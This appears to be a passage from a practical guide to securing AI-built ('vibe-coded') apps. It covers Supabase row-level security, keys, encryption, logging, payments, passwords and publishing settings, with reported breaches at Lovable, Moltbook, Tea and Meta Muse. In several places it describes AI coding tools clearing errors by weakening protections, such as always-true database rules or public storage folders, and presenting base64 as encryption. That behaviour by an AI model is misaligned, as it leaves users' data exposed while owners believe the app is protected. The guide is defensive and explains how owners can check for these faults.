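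The direct route can be safe, and it has one advantage over the traditional design. In the traditional design, every function on the server needs its own permission check, and agents often add the check to some functions and miss others. A database rule covers every request to a table, including requests from pages added later. But if the rule is missing, the whole table is open.

### One key to show and one to hide

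Every request to a Supabase database carries one of two kinds of key. The publishable key, called the "anon" key in older projects, identifies the project, and every visitor's browser receives it. Supabase's *Securing your data* states that this key isn't a secret. The secret key, called the "service role" key in older projects, is for programs on a server and bypasses row-level security.

The database assigns each request a role, and the rules refer to these roles. Snap's *API keys*, from the same copy of the documentation, lists the combinations.

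| Key in the request | Has the user signed in? | Role | Effect of row-level security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable | No | `anon` | The rules for strangers apply |
| Publishable | Yes | `authenticated` | The rules for signed-in users apply |
| Secret | Makes no difference | `service_role` | None |

When a patient signs in, she receives a token, a piece of text with a digital signature that proves who she is. Her browser sends the token with every request. She can change anything on the page, but she can't put another patient's identity in the token without making the signature invalid.

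A publishable key visible in an app's code is not a flaw, and replacing it wouldn't help because the next visitor's browser would receive the new one. *Using Supabase*, a documentation page for the phone-app toolkit Expo, explains that anyone with the project's address and key can query the database, so the data's privacy depends on row-level security. A secret key in the page, however, is an emergency because no rule can limit the access it gives.

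### The clinic's rules in words and in code

The manager's instructions become easier to check when somebody writes them out for each table in the database.

| Table | Patient | Therapist | Receptionist | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Own | Own patients' | All | All |
| Appointments | Own | Own calendar | All | All |
| Therapists' notes | None | Own patients' | None | None |
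| Payments | None | None | All | All |
| Log of who opened records | None | None | None | All |

Someone who hasn't signed in gets nothing from the database. Filling in the grid also reveals a gap that the AI will fill if nobody else does. The manager said therapists could see their own calendar but never mentioned contact details, and a calendar without patients' names is useless.

The rule for a patient's appointments takes five lines of SQL, the language of most databases.

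```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;

create policy "Patients read their own appointments"
on appointments for select
to authenticated
using ( auth.uid() = patient_id );
```

The first line switches on row-level security for the table. The rest is a policy, which is PostgreSQL's name for one rule. `for select` limits the policy to reading, so changing or cancelling a booking needs its own rule. `to authenticated` limits it to people who have signed in. In the last line, `auth.uid()` is the identity in the visitor's token, and the database returns a row only if that identity matches the patient recorded in it. If the page requests all the clinic's appointments, the woman recovering from knee surgery still gets only hers. A second policy does the same for therapists by comparing the identity with the therapist recorded in the row.

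The rule for the notes has to look something up, because a note doesn't record who may read it.

```sql
create policy "Therapists read notes on their own patients"
on notes for select
to authenticated
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from appointments
    where appointments.patient_id = notes.patient_id
    and appointments.therapist_id = auth.uid()
  )
);
```

The rule lets a therapist read a note if an appointment links them to the note's patient. It relies on the appointments table, so the rules for creating appointments must be equally strict. Patients should be able to book only for themselves and only with people on the clinic's list of therapists.

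Under this rule, a therapist can no longer open a patient's notes in the app once the patient's last appointment is deleted, which the manager might not expect. The clinic plans to delete appointments a year after the visit but must keep notes for much longer. It may want therapists to lose access at that point, since few people need old notes, but somebody should make that decision deliberately.

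Receptionists need a rule that depends on their job. Supabase's *Row Level Security* gives an example that lets people change a team's details only if a separate table lists them as members. The clinic could keep a similar staff table and let everyone listed there as a receptionist read the calendar. Nobody should be able to edit the staff table from a browser, or a patient could add herself to it as a receptionist.

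Whoever holds the clinic's Supabase account can open every table in the dashboard, including the notes, regardless of the policies. If the manager shouldn't read the notes, someone else has to hold the account.

### Rules that exist but allow too much

A database can have row-level security switched on, with a policy for every table, and still give everything away.

| Rule | Why it looks safe | What it allows |
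|---|---|---|
| Anyone may read every row | Row-level security is on | Strangers can read the whole table |
| Any signed-in user may read every row | The app has a login page | Anyone who registers can read the whole table |
| Patients may change their own row | It covers only their own data | A patient can change every field in the row, including "paid" if the app stores it there |
| Patients may read their own row, but an older rule lets everyone read | The new rule is correct | Everyone can still read, because either rule is enough |

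The first rule is right for data that is meant to be public. Supabase's documentation includes a rule like it for public profiles, with the condition `using (true)`, which every row meets. A café's menu could use the same rule, but on the clinic's table of contact details it would let anyone read the details of all 2,000 patients.

People who fix an app by adding rules can miss the problem in the last row of the table. PostgreSQL ordinarily returns a row if any one policy allows it, so a strict policy can't cancel a loose one. If a manager asks the AI to "add a rule so patients see only their own data", the AI may add it and leave the old, looser rule in place. It is better to ask for the complete list of rules on the database table and have the AI remove those that don't belong.

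Loose rules probably often start as fixes. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that once the protection is on, a request with the publishable key gets no data until somebody writes a policy. If the AI turns it on without writing one, the calendar goes blank and the manager reports that the appointments have vanished. The fastest way to bring them back is a rule that is always true. Deng and colleagues' audit found the same habit of clearing an error by weakening a protection.

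Claroc's tests with Grok show the second kind of mistake. In the team app and a second app that the firm built, Google sign-in worked properly, but uninvited accounts could read and edit customer records. Billions of people can get a Google account, so requiring one barely restricts access.

### A disputed flaw in Lovable's apps

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of the app builder Replit, found that apps made with Lovable often lacked secure row-level rules. Palmer (2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*) attributes this to the apps' design. They run mostly in the browser and leave storage and sign-in to outside services, so the burden of security falls on whoever sets up the app. On the companion page, Palmer (2025, *CVE-2025-48757*) describes the problem as rules that don't match the "business logic", meaning who is supposed to see what in the app. Using only the unprivileged key,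 outsiders could read personal data and passwords in some apps and add false records to some.

Palmer and a colleague had scanned 1,645 apps that Lovable displayed on its own site. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* reports that 170 of them (about 10%) let anyone see information about their users, such as names, email addresses and financial details. Some also exposed secret keys for AI services, which a thief could use at the owner's expense. Replit competes with Lovable, so its employees had a motive to look for flaws, but anyone who knows Supabase can follow the mechanism described in the two pages. The sample isn't random because Lovable chose which apps to display, and these may have been better than average or just more eye-catching.

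The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-48757 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's entry, marks it as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

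That argument is about who should fix the problem and doesn't settle whether strangers could read the data. It would be stronger if customers had written the rules, but Palmer describes the insufficient rules as the default. The problem does fit awkwardly in a catalogue of product flaws, because no single update to Lovable could repair apps that were already live.

### Moltbook, where anyone could read and write

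Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Red Sky Alliance's *What is Moltbook & Why Did it Attract Our Attention?* reproduces an account by the cloud security company Wiz, whose researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors. Within minutes, they found a Supabase key in the code sent to the browser. The key let them read and write every table in the database.

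Moltbook's publicly visible database key is a type that is normally safe to show, but Moltbook had no row-level security behind it, so strangers could access the database as if they were administrators. Replacing the key would not have fixed this. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database* gets nearer to the cause than Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, which calls the visible key a single point of failure. Much of the coverage also led with the key.

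According to Fortune (2026), outsiders could access thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the keys of 1.5 million agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that most of the activity came from humans running fleets of bots, so the number of email addresses is a better guide than the number of agents to how many people the exposure affected.

The write access matters as much here as the leak, because a stranger could have changed any agent's posts, and other agents would have read the altered versions.

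### An education app that let in the wrong people

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable hosted and recommended on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes the worst one as a reversed access check that gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked signed-in users.

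SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that the database was again on Supabase, which handled both sign-in and storage. Kapernikov's *Lovable App Exposes 18 000 Users*, a first-person account of the test, reports 18,697 exposed users on three continents. When the researcher reported the problem, Lovable closed the support ticket.

Once the story reached the press, Lovable contacted the app's owner. According to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*, a summary of The Register's reporting, the company pointed to its scans before publication and said it didn't host the vulnerable database. Both points may be accurate, but the company had picked this app as an example for other customers. The backwards check was a different mistake from Moltbook's, because someone skimming the code would have seen that the protection was there, even though it did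 the opposite of what it was meant to do.

### What Crissy Field counted

The largest survey of Lovable apps so far, by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, came out in November 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) gives a careful account of the results. News stories have made some of the figures sound worse than they are.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
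|---|---|---|
| 159,041 | Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026 | Whether most of them are safe, since the firm didn't examine them |
| 34,545 | Projects that keep their data in Supabase, which the firm did examine | Whether the data is protected |
| 24,664 | Sites that send database records to a visitor who hasn't signed in, as soon as the page loads | Whether those records are private |
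| 7,403 | Sites where the readable records include email addresses | Whether the addresses are private |
| About 4,000 | Sites that a classifier flagged as exposing sensitive data | Whether a person confirmed each one |

The 24,664 include sites like a café's that loads its menu from Supabase, or a sports club's that lists its fixtures, so MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026), a Spanish news report, is misleading when it describes them as apps with open databases. Most websites exist to show something to people who haven't signed in, so it isn't alarming that 71% of the Supabase projects do.

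The figure of 7,403 comes closer to measuring a privacy problem. To get it, the researchers went beyond the first page load and sent further read-only requests with the key that every visitor's browser already has. They found email addresses in 10,560 tables. They warn against treating this as a confirmed rate of leaks, because some addresses are public contacts and others are test data.

The figure of about 4,000 is probably the most useful. *Lovable AI Data Leak*, a programmer's blog post (Ganglani, 2026), explains that a classifier identified these sites, counting only those it was at least 85% confident about. Ganglani gives the share as 15.9% of all Lovable apps on Supabase, which can't be right, because that would be nearly 5,500 apps. It fits as a share of the 24,664 sites, since 15.9% of those is 3,922. About 11% of all 34,545 Supabase projects exposed data that looked sensitive.

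That is close to the 10% that Palmer and a colleague found in 2025. The match may be partly coincidence, since one group tested showcased apps and the other used whatever a web archive had stored. Even so, the two results give little sign of progress.

The examples are clearer than the totals. They include more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, over 80,000 profiles from a forum, more than 200,000 chat messages and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers, as well as contracts, invoices, payment data and photos. Ganglani describes passport scans, but KIberblick mentions only passport numbers. The difference matters to the travellers because a scan also shows a face, a signature and a birth date.

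The survey's figures could be too high or too low. Crissy Field sells security reviews, its sample isn't representative of all Lovable apps, and its classifier makes mistakes. On the other hand, the researchers didn't download whole databases, so each exposed collection may be larger than what they saw. They also skipped the built-in database that Lovable introduced in late 2025, which new customers may well be using instead.

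Nobody knows whether anyone else found the records first. Handelsblatt reported that data thieves could have used the weakness for at least a year, but this does not show that anyone did. Crissy Field has not published the exact faults, to avoid showing others how to exploit them.

### Lovable's reply

Handelsblatt received its first tips in August and asked Lovable about them, and the company called the matter an industry-wide problem. Lovable's documentation makes users responsible for ensuring that an app is secure enough for its purpose.

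Lovable is right that the problem extends beyond its own product. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by the vendor Abbi Labs, cites a September 2026 study by the security company UpGuard of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, whatever tool built them. UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of those databases held personal data. It tried only one kind of table at each site, so the true number is probably higher. KIberblick reports that in May Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found nearly half of the Supabase databases open.

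These studies give rates from about 5% to nearly half because they sampled different sites and defined "open" differently. They all found that the fault is common, which fits Lovable's answer. But although other companies have the same problem, Lovable's tool still writes the database rules, or omits them, for people who chose it because they can't do this themselves.

### New defaults and old tables

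Since 30 October 2026, Supabase has made new tables unreachable through the interface that browsers use unless somebody grants access. Tables created earlier keep the access they had, so the change doesn't protect the existing tables of an app built that summer. Crissy Field's data ends in September, so it can't show whether the change works.

Supabase now controls access to a table in two ways. Grants determine whether a role can reach the table at all, and policies determine which rows it gets. The official instructions recommend enabling row-level security, revoking all existing grants from anonymous visitors and signed-in users, and then granting only what the app needs. For the clinic, anonymous visitors need no grants on any of the five tables. Signed-in users need to read and add appointments, but nobody needs to delete log entries through a browser.

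The new default should prevent accidental exposure of a table that the AI creates for some side purpose and forgets about. It won't help much with the appointments table, which has to be reachable for people to book. Once the AI has granted access to that table, its security depends on the policies again.

Supabase's Security Advisor lists tables without protection, and Lovable runs a quick scan for missing rules whenever someone publishes an app. Lovable also has a deeper scan that the owner has to start by hand, but it warns that neither scan guarantees security. Both tools are good at detecting tables that have no rule. They don't check rules against this clinic's own restrictions, so a rule that lets all staff read the notes might pass even though receptionists shouldn't see them. The manager has to compare the actual policies with the grid of who may see what, and can ask the AI to translate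 each policy into one plain sentence to help with this.

The clinic could also return to the traditional design for the notes table, blocking direct access from the browser and having a small server program fetch the notes. This is safer only if the program checks permissions properly. If it uses the secret key, row-level security no longer applies, and a forgotten check in the program exposes every note. This is a risk with AI-written code, since most of the access-control flaws in Deng and colleagues' audit were in the back end. The program can instead send the therapist's token with the publishable key. The database then still applies its policies, so a stranger could read a note only if both the program's check and the database's policy failed.

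## Storing medical notes, ID scans, face images, card details and keys

Row-level security controls who can read the rows of a database, but it doesn't cover copies of the same information in backups, error logs, photo storage and other companies' systems. Protecting those copies takes encryption, private storage and deletion, and AI-generated code can get all of these wrong without users noticing. In Deng and colleagues' audit, 36.5% of the 200 apps had a "cryptographic failure", such as fake encryption or an exposed key. The reviewers rated 52 of the 112 cryptographic failures critical (46%), compared with 18% of all the flaws they found.

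### Medical notes

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The clinic's app can encrypt the therapists' notes at several points, and each protects them against different accidents.

| Where the encryption happens | Someone intercepts the connection | Someone steals the disk | A backup file leaks | A database rule is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between browser and server (HTTPS) | Protects | No help | No help | No help |
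| On the hosting company's disks | No help | Protects | Usually no help | No help |
| On each note, before the app stores it | No help | Protects | Protects | Protects |

Hosting companies usually encrypt connections and disks, so the owner of almost any app can truthfully say that its data is encrypted. But the database decrypts the data for every request it answers, including a stranger's if its access rules allow it. Supabase encrypts its disks, but strangers could still read every table in the database it hosted for Moltbook.

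A small program on the server can encrypt each note separately with a key that the clinic keeps outside the database, and decrypt the note when the right therapist asks for it. The notes in a leaked backup are then unreadable. However, the database can no longer search the notes, and losing the key means losing every note, so the clinic needs a second copy of the key, stored away from the backups. As with any server program, a missing permission check would also expose the notes. Encryption is probably worth the extra work for the notes but not for the calendar.

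### Encryption that only looks real

Notes can look like gibberish in a database without being protected, so a manager who asks the AI to encrypt them may think it has when it hasn't. Base64, for example, is a standard way of writing any data using 64 ordinary characters. It turns the manager's test note "INVENTED NOTE 14" into `SU5WRU5URUQgTk9URSAxNA==`. Base64 only rewrites every three characters as four, without a key, so anyone can reverse it in a second.

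One app in Deng and colleagues' audit passed sign-in tokens through an AI-written function called "encrypt" before storing them in the visitor's browser. The function only applied base64, and a comment described it as suitable for a demo. Someone skimming the code could have thought the tokens were encrypted.

In another app, the AI called `createCipherGCM`, a function that doesn't exist in the toolkit it was using. The name looks plausible because GCM is a real and widely trusted type of encryption. The call failed, but the app's error handling caught the failure, and the app kept storing secrets without effective encryption. The researchers found only 13 flaws of this kind, partly because most invented functions visibly break an app and get fixed.

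One project followed its instructions by hiding a secret key with a Caesar cipher. A comment in the published code explained how far to shift each character.

A manager can catch most of these problems without reading code by saving the same invented note for two test patients and looking at the stored values in the database dashboard. If the note is readable, it isn't encrypted. If both values are the same unreadable string, the app is probably using base64 or something nearly as weak, because sound encryption normally mixes in a fresh random value each time. Two different strings are a good sign but not proof of sound encryption. The manager can also ask where the key is, since base64 doesn't have one.

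### What the logs should and shouldn't contain

The clinic's access log should record who opened which note and when, but not what the note said. This is harder to build when browsers query the database directly, because PostgreSQL can run extra code automatically when someone changes a row, but not when someone reads one. If the AI has the web page write the log entry instead, the log will miss anyone who queries the database without using the page. The server program that decrypts the notes can solve this by writing the entry before it returns a note. The manager can test it by opening an invented note as a therapist and checking that an entry appears.

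Error logs, by contrast, usually contain too much. Ouatiti and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-4o that found an "over-logging" rate of nearly 83%. The redundant entries were often at the start or end of a function, where it receives or returns a patient's details.

*Towards Secure Logging* (2026), which sorts logging flaws into ten patterns, gives an example from Apache Commons Net, which is widely used, human-written software. When an error occurred, the program printed the full technical trace, including the names and line numbers of its internal parts. Such traces often end up in log files. The main risk of a trace like this is that it helps an attacker, but error messages can also contain patients' data. If the clinic's server program tries to save a note without a required field, PostgreSQL's error message can include the contents of the failed row.

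The safe pattern is to log a record number and an error code, and to show the user only a general message. *Sensitive Data Exposure in AI-Generated Code*, a guide from the European research network organisation GÉANT, gives an unsafe example that prints the user's password to the log and a safe one that prints only the username. For a clinic, even the username may reveal too much if it's an email address.

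Many analytics services collect the address of each page a visitor opens, so they can receive health details even if no one sends them a record. An address ending in `/keller/knee-surgery`, for example, contains a name and an operation. The clinic has removed its visitor counter, but an owner who keeps one should have the AI use random record numbers in page addresses and leave the counter off any page that shows patient data.

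Privacy claims over health data can be expensive. In April 2026, in a case that did not involve AI-written code, a US judge gave preliminary approval to $56 million in settlements over the tracking of health data from the period-tracking app Flo. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026), Google would pay $48 million and Flo $8 million to about 12 million users, or less than $5 each before legal fees.

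### ID scans and photographs

The clinic has dropped its face photos, but some apps need images. For example, a car-sharing club that vibe-codes its sign-up form has to see each new member's driving licence.

The club should keep the scans in private storage, where knowing a file's address isn't enough to open it. When a staff member needs to see a licence, the server checks their permission and asks the storage service for a temporary link. The link contains an expiry time and a signature that the service calculates from the file name and that time, so changing the time makes the link invalid. Until the link expires, anyone who has it can open the scan, and links end up in browser histories and forwarded emails. The link should therefore last only about a minute, which is enough for the picture to load.

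Once somebody has checked the licence, the club can delete the scan and store just one line, such as "licence checked 3 March, valid until 2031". If a law requires the club to keep a copy, the club should still set a date to delete it.

The usual failure is a public storage folder. An image in a public folder appears as soon as the AI puts its address on the page, while one in a private folder stays broken until the code for temporary links works. An AI told that "the photos won't load" can therefore fix the problem by making the folder public. Long random file names don't prevent exposure, because anyone who gets an address can use it indefinitely. The owner can check by opening a test image's address in a private browser window without signing in, then trying again the next day.

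Photos can also contain hidden information, such as where they were taken. The app should remove it when the user uploads the photo.

### The Tea breach

Tea is a US app where women anonymously share warnings about men they have dated. Early on, it required a selfie and a photo ID to ensure only women signed up. On 25 July 2025, the company discovered that outsiders had got into an old storage system containing about 72,000 images. According to Tea's *Update Regarding Cybersecurity Incident*, about 13,000 were selfies and ID photos, and 59,000 came from posts, comments and direct messages.

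The storage was on Firebase, Google's service for app developers, and anyone could access it without signing in. Erbosoft's *Spilling the Tea* (2025), a programmer's blog post, reports that a user of the message board 4chan found it and shared the download link.

Deleting the images promptly would have prevented the worst of this. Tea stopped asking for IDs in 2023, but it still had the old ones two years later. In the FAQ in its notice, under "I thought the selfies were deleted?", the company said it had archived them to comply with law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. It also said it had no evidence that the photos could be linked to specific users in the app, but a driving licence shows its holder's name. Willison notes in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak* that many of the photos also included location data, and that maps of Tea users were circulating online.

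Within days, a researcher found a second exposure. 404 Media's *A Second Tea Breach Reveals Users' DMs About Abortions and Cheating* reports that it exposed more than a million private messages, some only a week old, although Tea had said the first incident affected old data. SC Media's *More Tea app user info spilled in new leak* explains that users' own keys could open the message database. The system checked that someone was a user but not whose messages they were allowed to read. Tea took its messaging feature offline.

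Many people blamed AI for the Tea leak. Digital Watch's *Women-only dating app Tea suffers catastrophic data leak* opens by attributing it to "unsecured AI-generated code", but its only support is the claims of unnamed critics. Willison is confident that this is wrong because Tea said the storage dated from before February 2024, long before vibe coding could produce a system like this. According to Erbosoft, Jan Kammerath, who took apart Tea's Android app, also thought vibe coding unlikely, arguing that no recent model would make mistakes as obvious as leaving keys and the storage folder's name inside the app.

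Willison's argument is much better than Kammerath's, since audits of vibe-coded apps keep finding such mistakes. But Willison relies on Tea's own dates, and Digital Watch reports that some of the leaked documents were from 2025. The message database is harder to date. It held messages going back to 2023, so it probably predates vibe coding too, but somebody could have changed its access rules later. There is no public evidence that AI wrote any of the code responsible, and the dates make it very unlikely for the images.

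Several users sued, and a California court combined most of the cases in September 2025. *Tea Dating Advice*, a page by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, lists the combined case as pending. In January 2026 Tea asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the users' claims relied on speculative future harms, according to MLex's *Tea dating app moves to dismiss amended privacy complaint related to breach* (2026).

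### Signing in with a face

An app can let people sign in with their face without receiving any data about it. The usual method is a passkey, a pair of linked digital keys that the user's phone creates for one app. The phone keeps the private key and sends the public one to the server. At each sign-in, the server sends a new random number. The phone checks the user's face against the scan it already holds and, if they match, signs the number with the private key. The server uses the public key to check the signature. An outsider who copied the whole database would get only public keys, which can't be used to sign in.

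The risky alternative is for the app to upload a picture and compare it on the server with a stored face template, a list of numbers that describes the face. A leaked template is a permanent problem for the person it describes. According to *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the security guidelines of the US standards agency NIST don't accept a biometric by itself as a way of signing in. It may only unlock a physical device such as a phone. An app that shows its own camera window at sign-in, instead of the phone's usual face or fingerprint prompt, is probably collecting images.

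Matching faces on a server also produces more mistakes. The NIST guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons. A phone compares a face with its owner's and perhaps one other person's. If a camera at the clinic's reception compared each visitor with all 2,000 patients, a stranger would match at least one of them about 18% of the time at that error rate (1 − 0.9999^2000).

### Card and bank details

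The clinic has decided not to store card numbers, but it could still handle them unintentionally. If the AI builds a card form into the booking page, the numbers pass through the clinic's code and may end up in an error log.

The safe way to take card payments is on a page that the payment company runs. When a patient presses "pay", the clinic's server sends the amount to the payment company and gets back the address of a page where the patient types the card number. The company then sends the server a signed message confirming the payment, and the app stores "paid", the date and a reference number. The clinic can use the reference number to make a refund, but a thief can't use it to buy anything.

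After a patient pays, their browser returns to a page in the app, often one that says "payment successful". If generated code marks the appointment as paid when that page opens, anyone who knows its address can skip the payment. The app should wait for the payment company's message and check the signature. It should also get the price from the server, because a patient can change anything their browser sends. These failures show up as mismatches between the app's list of paid appointments and the payment company's records.

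A hosted payment page greatly reduces the operator's duties under the card industry's rules. Merchants who hand the whole card payment over to a provider can usually fill in the shortest self-assessment questionnaire, which has a few dozen requirements instead of more than two hundred. If the clinic embeds the provider's form in its own page instead of sending patients to a separate one, it must also confirm that its site isn't open to attacks by malicious scripts, which is hard to do if nobody has read the code. Some duties remain in either case, because an intruder who can change the clinic's app could send patients to a fake payment page.

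For direct debits, the payment company can also collect the account number and give the app a reference. Apps that need to read a customer's transactions, such as bookkeeping tools, should use the bank's official connection, where the customer approves access on the bank's site and can withdraw it later. An app that asks for customers' online banking passwords is unsafe, however well it stores them.

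### Passwords

An app should be able to check a password without storing it. It can do this with a hash, a calculation that is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. *Hash chaining degrades security at Facebook* (2025) explains the usual method, in which the site stores only the hash, hashes whatever the user types at the next sign-in, and compares the two. Before hashing each password, the site also adds a random value called a salt. Without salts, a thief with the clinic's database could test each guess against all 2,000 patients at once, and two patients with the same password would have the same hash.

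A password hash should also be slow to compute. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters (26^8). With a fast hash, hardware that makes ten billion guesses a second could try them all in 21 seconds. With a hash that takes a tenth of a second, a thief running 1,000 guesses at a time would need about eight months. A patient signing in would hardly notice the delay.

AI tools now mostly store passwords safely. Singh and colleagues asked five set-ups, including Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot, to build a small web app with a login, without mentioning security. Four used a strong, slow hash for the passwords, but Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used SHA, which is fast. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) found plain-text passwords and missing salts in code from older models such as GPT-4o.

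*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) found that AI did better than people at storing passwords. The open-weight models it tested, which anyone can download, used a strong hash in all 41 password-storage samples, compared with 17% of answers on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The models' result is convincing because the samples cover three programming languages and there are 41 of them, but the human figure represents only one of six answers.

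The rest of the login was weaker. None of Singh and colleagues' five basic apps locked an account after repeated wrong passwords, although the prompt asked for production-ready code. When the researchers gave each tool a summary of the NIST guidelines and asked it to list and fix what was missing, all five added a lockout. Asking for production-ready code helped in Deng and colleagues' replay experiment, but it doesn't replace a checklist.

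Copying advice on password storage can also create security flaws. GÉANT's recommended example hashes the password before sending it to the server. If the server accepts that hash as proof of identity, a thief who copies the stored hashes can sign in by sending one. The server should receive the password over an encrypted connection and hash it there.

The clinic's simplest choice is to let Supabase's sign-in service handle passwords. If the AI has created a table with a "password" column anyway, the manager should ask why. If the "forgotten password" email contains the old password, the app has stored it in a form that someone can read.

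### Backups

Hashing passwords limits the damage when other protections fail. One app's owner uploaded its database backups to a public GitHub page. Deng and colleagues found that the backups were unencrypted, so users' names and email addresses were readable. But the app had hashed its passwords with bcrypt, a slow method, set to 4,096 rounds, so strong passwords were probably safe from guessing.

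Keeping backups outside the project folder is safer because the owner doesn't have to remember to exclude them. The hosting company can make backups automatically and keep them in private storage, with a deletion date for each. An owner who needs a separate copy should encrypt it and keep the password somewhere else.

### Secret keys

The clinic's server needs secret keys for the payment company, the messaging company and the database. The AI should store them in the hosting service's settings for secrets, where the server program can read them while it runs, and never in the code.

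Models usually keep keys out of the code when handling keys is the point of the task. In Rashidi's test, no model wrote the key into the code when asked to load one. But when the key was a side issue, as in connecting a sign-in service, the study's text search flagged a secret in 36% of the samples. Some of these were probably placeholders for the programmer to replace, which a text search can't distinguish from real secrets.

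Moving a key from the code into the settings isn't enough if the page still needs it, because tools that package an app's front end often copy certain settings into the files every visitor downloads. GÉANT's corrected example rightly takes the key from the settings, but then adds it to the web address of the request, which servers commonly log.

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% from the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Supabase keys accounted for more than 248,600 detections, nearly eleven times as many as in 2024, though GitGuardian doesn't separate secret keys from publishable ones, which are harmless.

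The most quoted figure is that 3.2% of AI-assisted commits leaked secrets, against a baseline of 1.5% for all public commits. The 3.2% covers only commits that list Claude Code as co-author. GitGuardian's definition of AI-assisted is broader and includes any commit made by an AI tool's own account, or made by a person with a line naming an AI tool as co-author. Code that people pasted from a chatbot without credit counts towards the baseline.

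The annual figure for Claude Code, 3.2% or 32 per 1,000 commits, is also hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly data. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human programmers. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, and more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was low. GitGuardian may have counted the two differently. The monthly figures still suggest that Claude Code leaked secrets at a much higher rate than people in mid-2025 and at about the same rate by the end of the year. Its commits were also about twice as long as people's for much of the year, which gave each one more room for a mistake.

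GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as simply a failure of the tool, because people decide what to publish. That is fair for programmers, who know what a key looks like, but the clinic's manager may not recognize one.

Keeping a project private protects its keys less than people expect. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal projects it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, probably because people are less careful with code they don't expect outsiders to see. A private project can later become public, and an intruder who gets into it can read the keys.

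After a leak, the clinic has to cancel the key with the company that issued it, even if the project is now private. If there is no sign of misuse, it can first create a new key, put it in the server's settings and check that the app still works. If someone is already using the old key, the clinic should cancel it immediately, even though bookings will be down for an hour. Many owners never cancel their leaked keys. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked when they leaked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

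## Choosing who can open the published app

Database rules and private storage limit what a stranger can get from the clinic's app. The visibility setting, which the manager chooses when publishing, controls whether a stranger can open the app at all. Choosing it takes one click and no technical skill, but people have exposed hospital records and confidential company documents by choosing the wrong setting.

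### Two closed settings and two open ones

| Setting | Who can open the app | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Only you | The owner, after signing in to the app builder | Building and testing |
| Invited users | People the owner has listed, after signing in | A staff rota or a tool for one team |
| Anyone with the link | Anyone who has the address, however they got it | A quiz or a party invitation |
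| Public | Everyone, and a gallery or search engine may list it | A café's menu |

Grok Build offers the first three, according to KIberblick. Other app builders may use different names or treat the last two as one setting.

With "Only you" and "Invited users", the hosting company's server checks the visitor's identity before it sends the app. With the other two settings, it sends the app to any browser that requests it. An app open to anyone with the link is therefore as unprotected as a public one, though strangers may take longer to find it.

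The setting covers the app's pages but not necessarily its data. If visitors' browsers query a Supabase database directly, that database has its own address, which stays reachable after the app is switched to "Only you". Anyone who loaded the page before the switch already has the publishable key, so the database rules still have to protect the data.

### How strangers find an address nobody gave them

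Strangers can get an app's address without guessing it. Owners can easily mistake the address for a private one because it often contains a random string that nobody is likely to guess.

People often pass on the link to a published app. A receptionist might send it to a colleague, who posts it in a group chat, and once it appears anywhere public, a search engine may list the page. Red Access found thousands of AI-built apps in its May 2026 survey through ordinary Google and Bing searches. In WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, its chief executive, Dor Zvi, described finding them as surprisingly easy.

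Internet lookup records are a less obvious way for strangers to find an app. Before a browser can open an app, it has to look up the app's name to find the computer that hosts it. These lookups can leave records that make the name discoverable, even if the owner sent the link to only a few people (Popular AI, 2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*). Claroc found the Grok apps in such records without being invited to any of them.

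A month earlier, Claroc had found the same weakness in Muse, Meta's AI agent. Muse users could share a conversation through a link whose hostname, the part of an address that browsers look up, combined the conversation's title with a random code. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Claroc found more than 6,800 shared conversations in lookup records. Claroc explained that "a hostname is not a secret". The conversations included a loan application, an internal revenue analysis for a managing director and a staff holiday plan with names. Muse also had a standard file meant to keep search engines away, but it didn't help.

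Because the names included the titles, anyone reading the records could see what people had been discussing without opening a page. Meta switched off sharing in October 2026, and David Singleton, announcing this on X, called the problem a design flaw. Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) describes the switch-off as a suspension while Meta considers changes. According to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026), researchers retested 40 of the pages and none opened, but the pages' addresses were still in the records.

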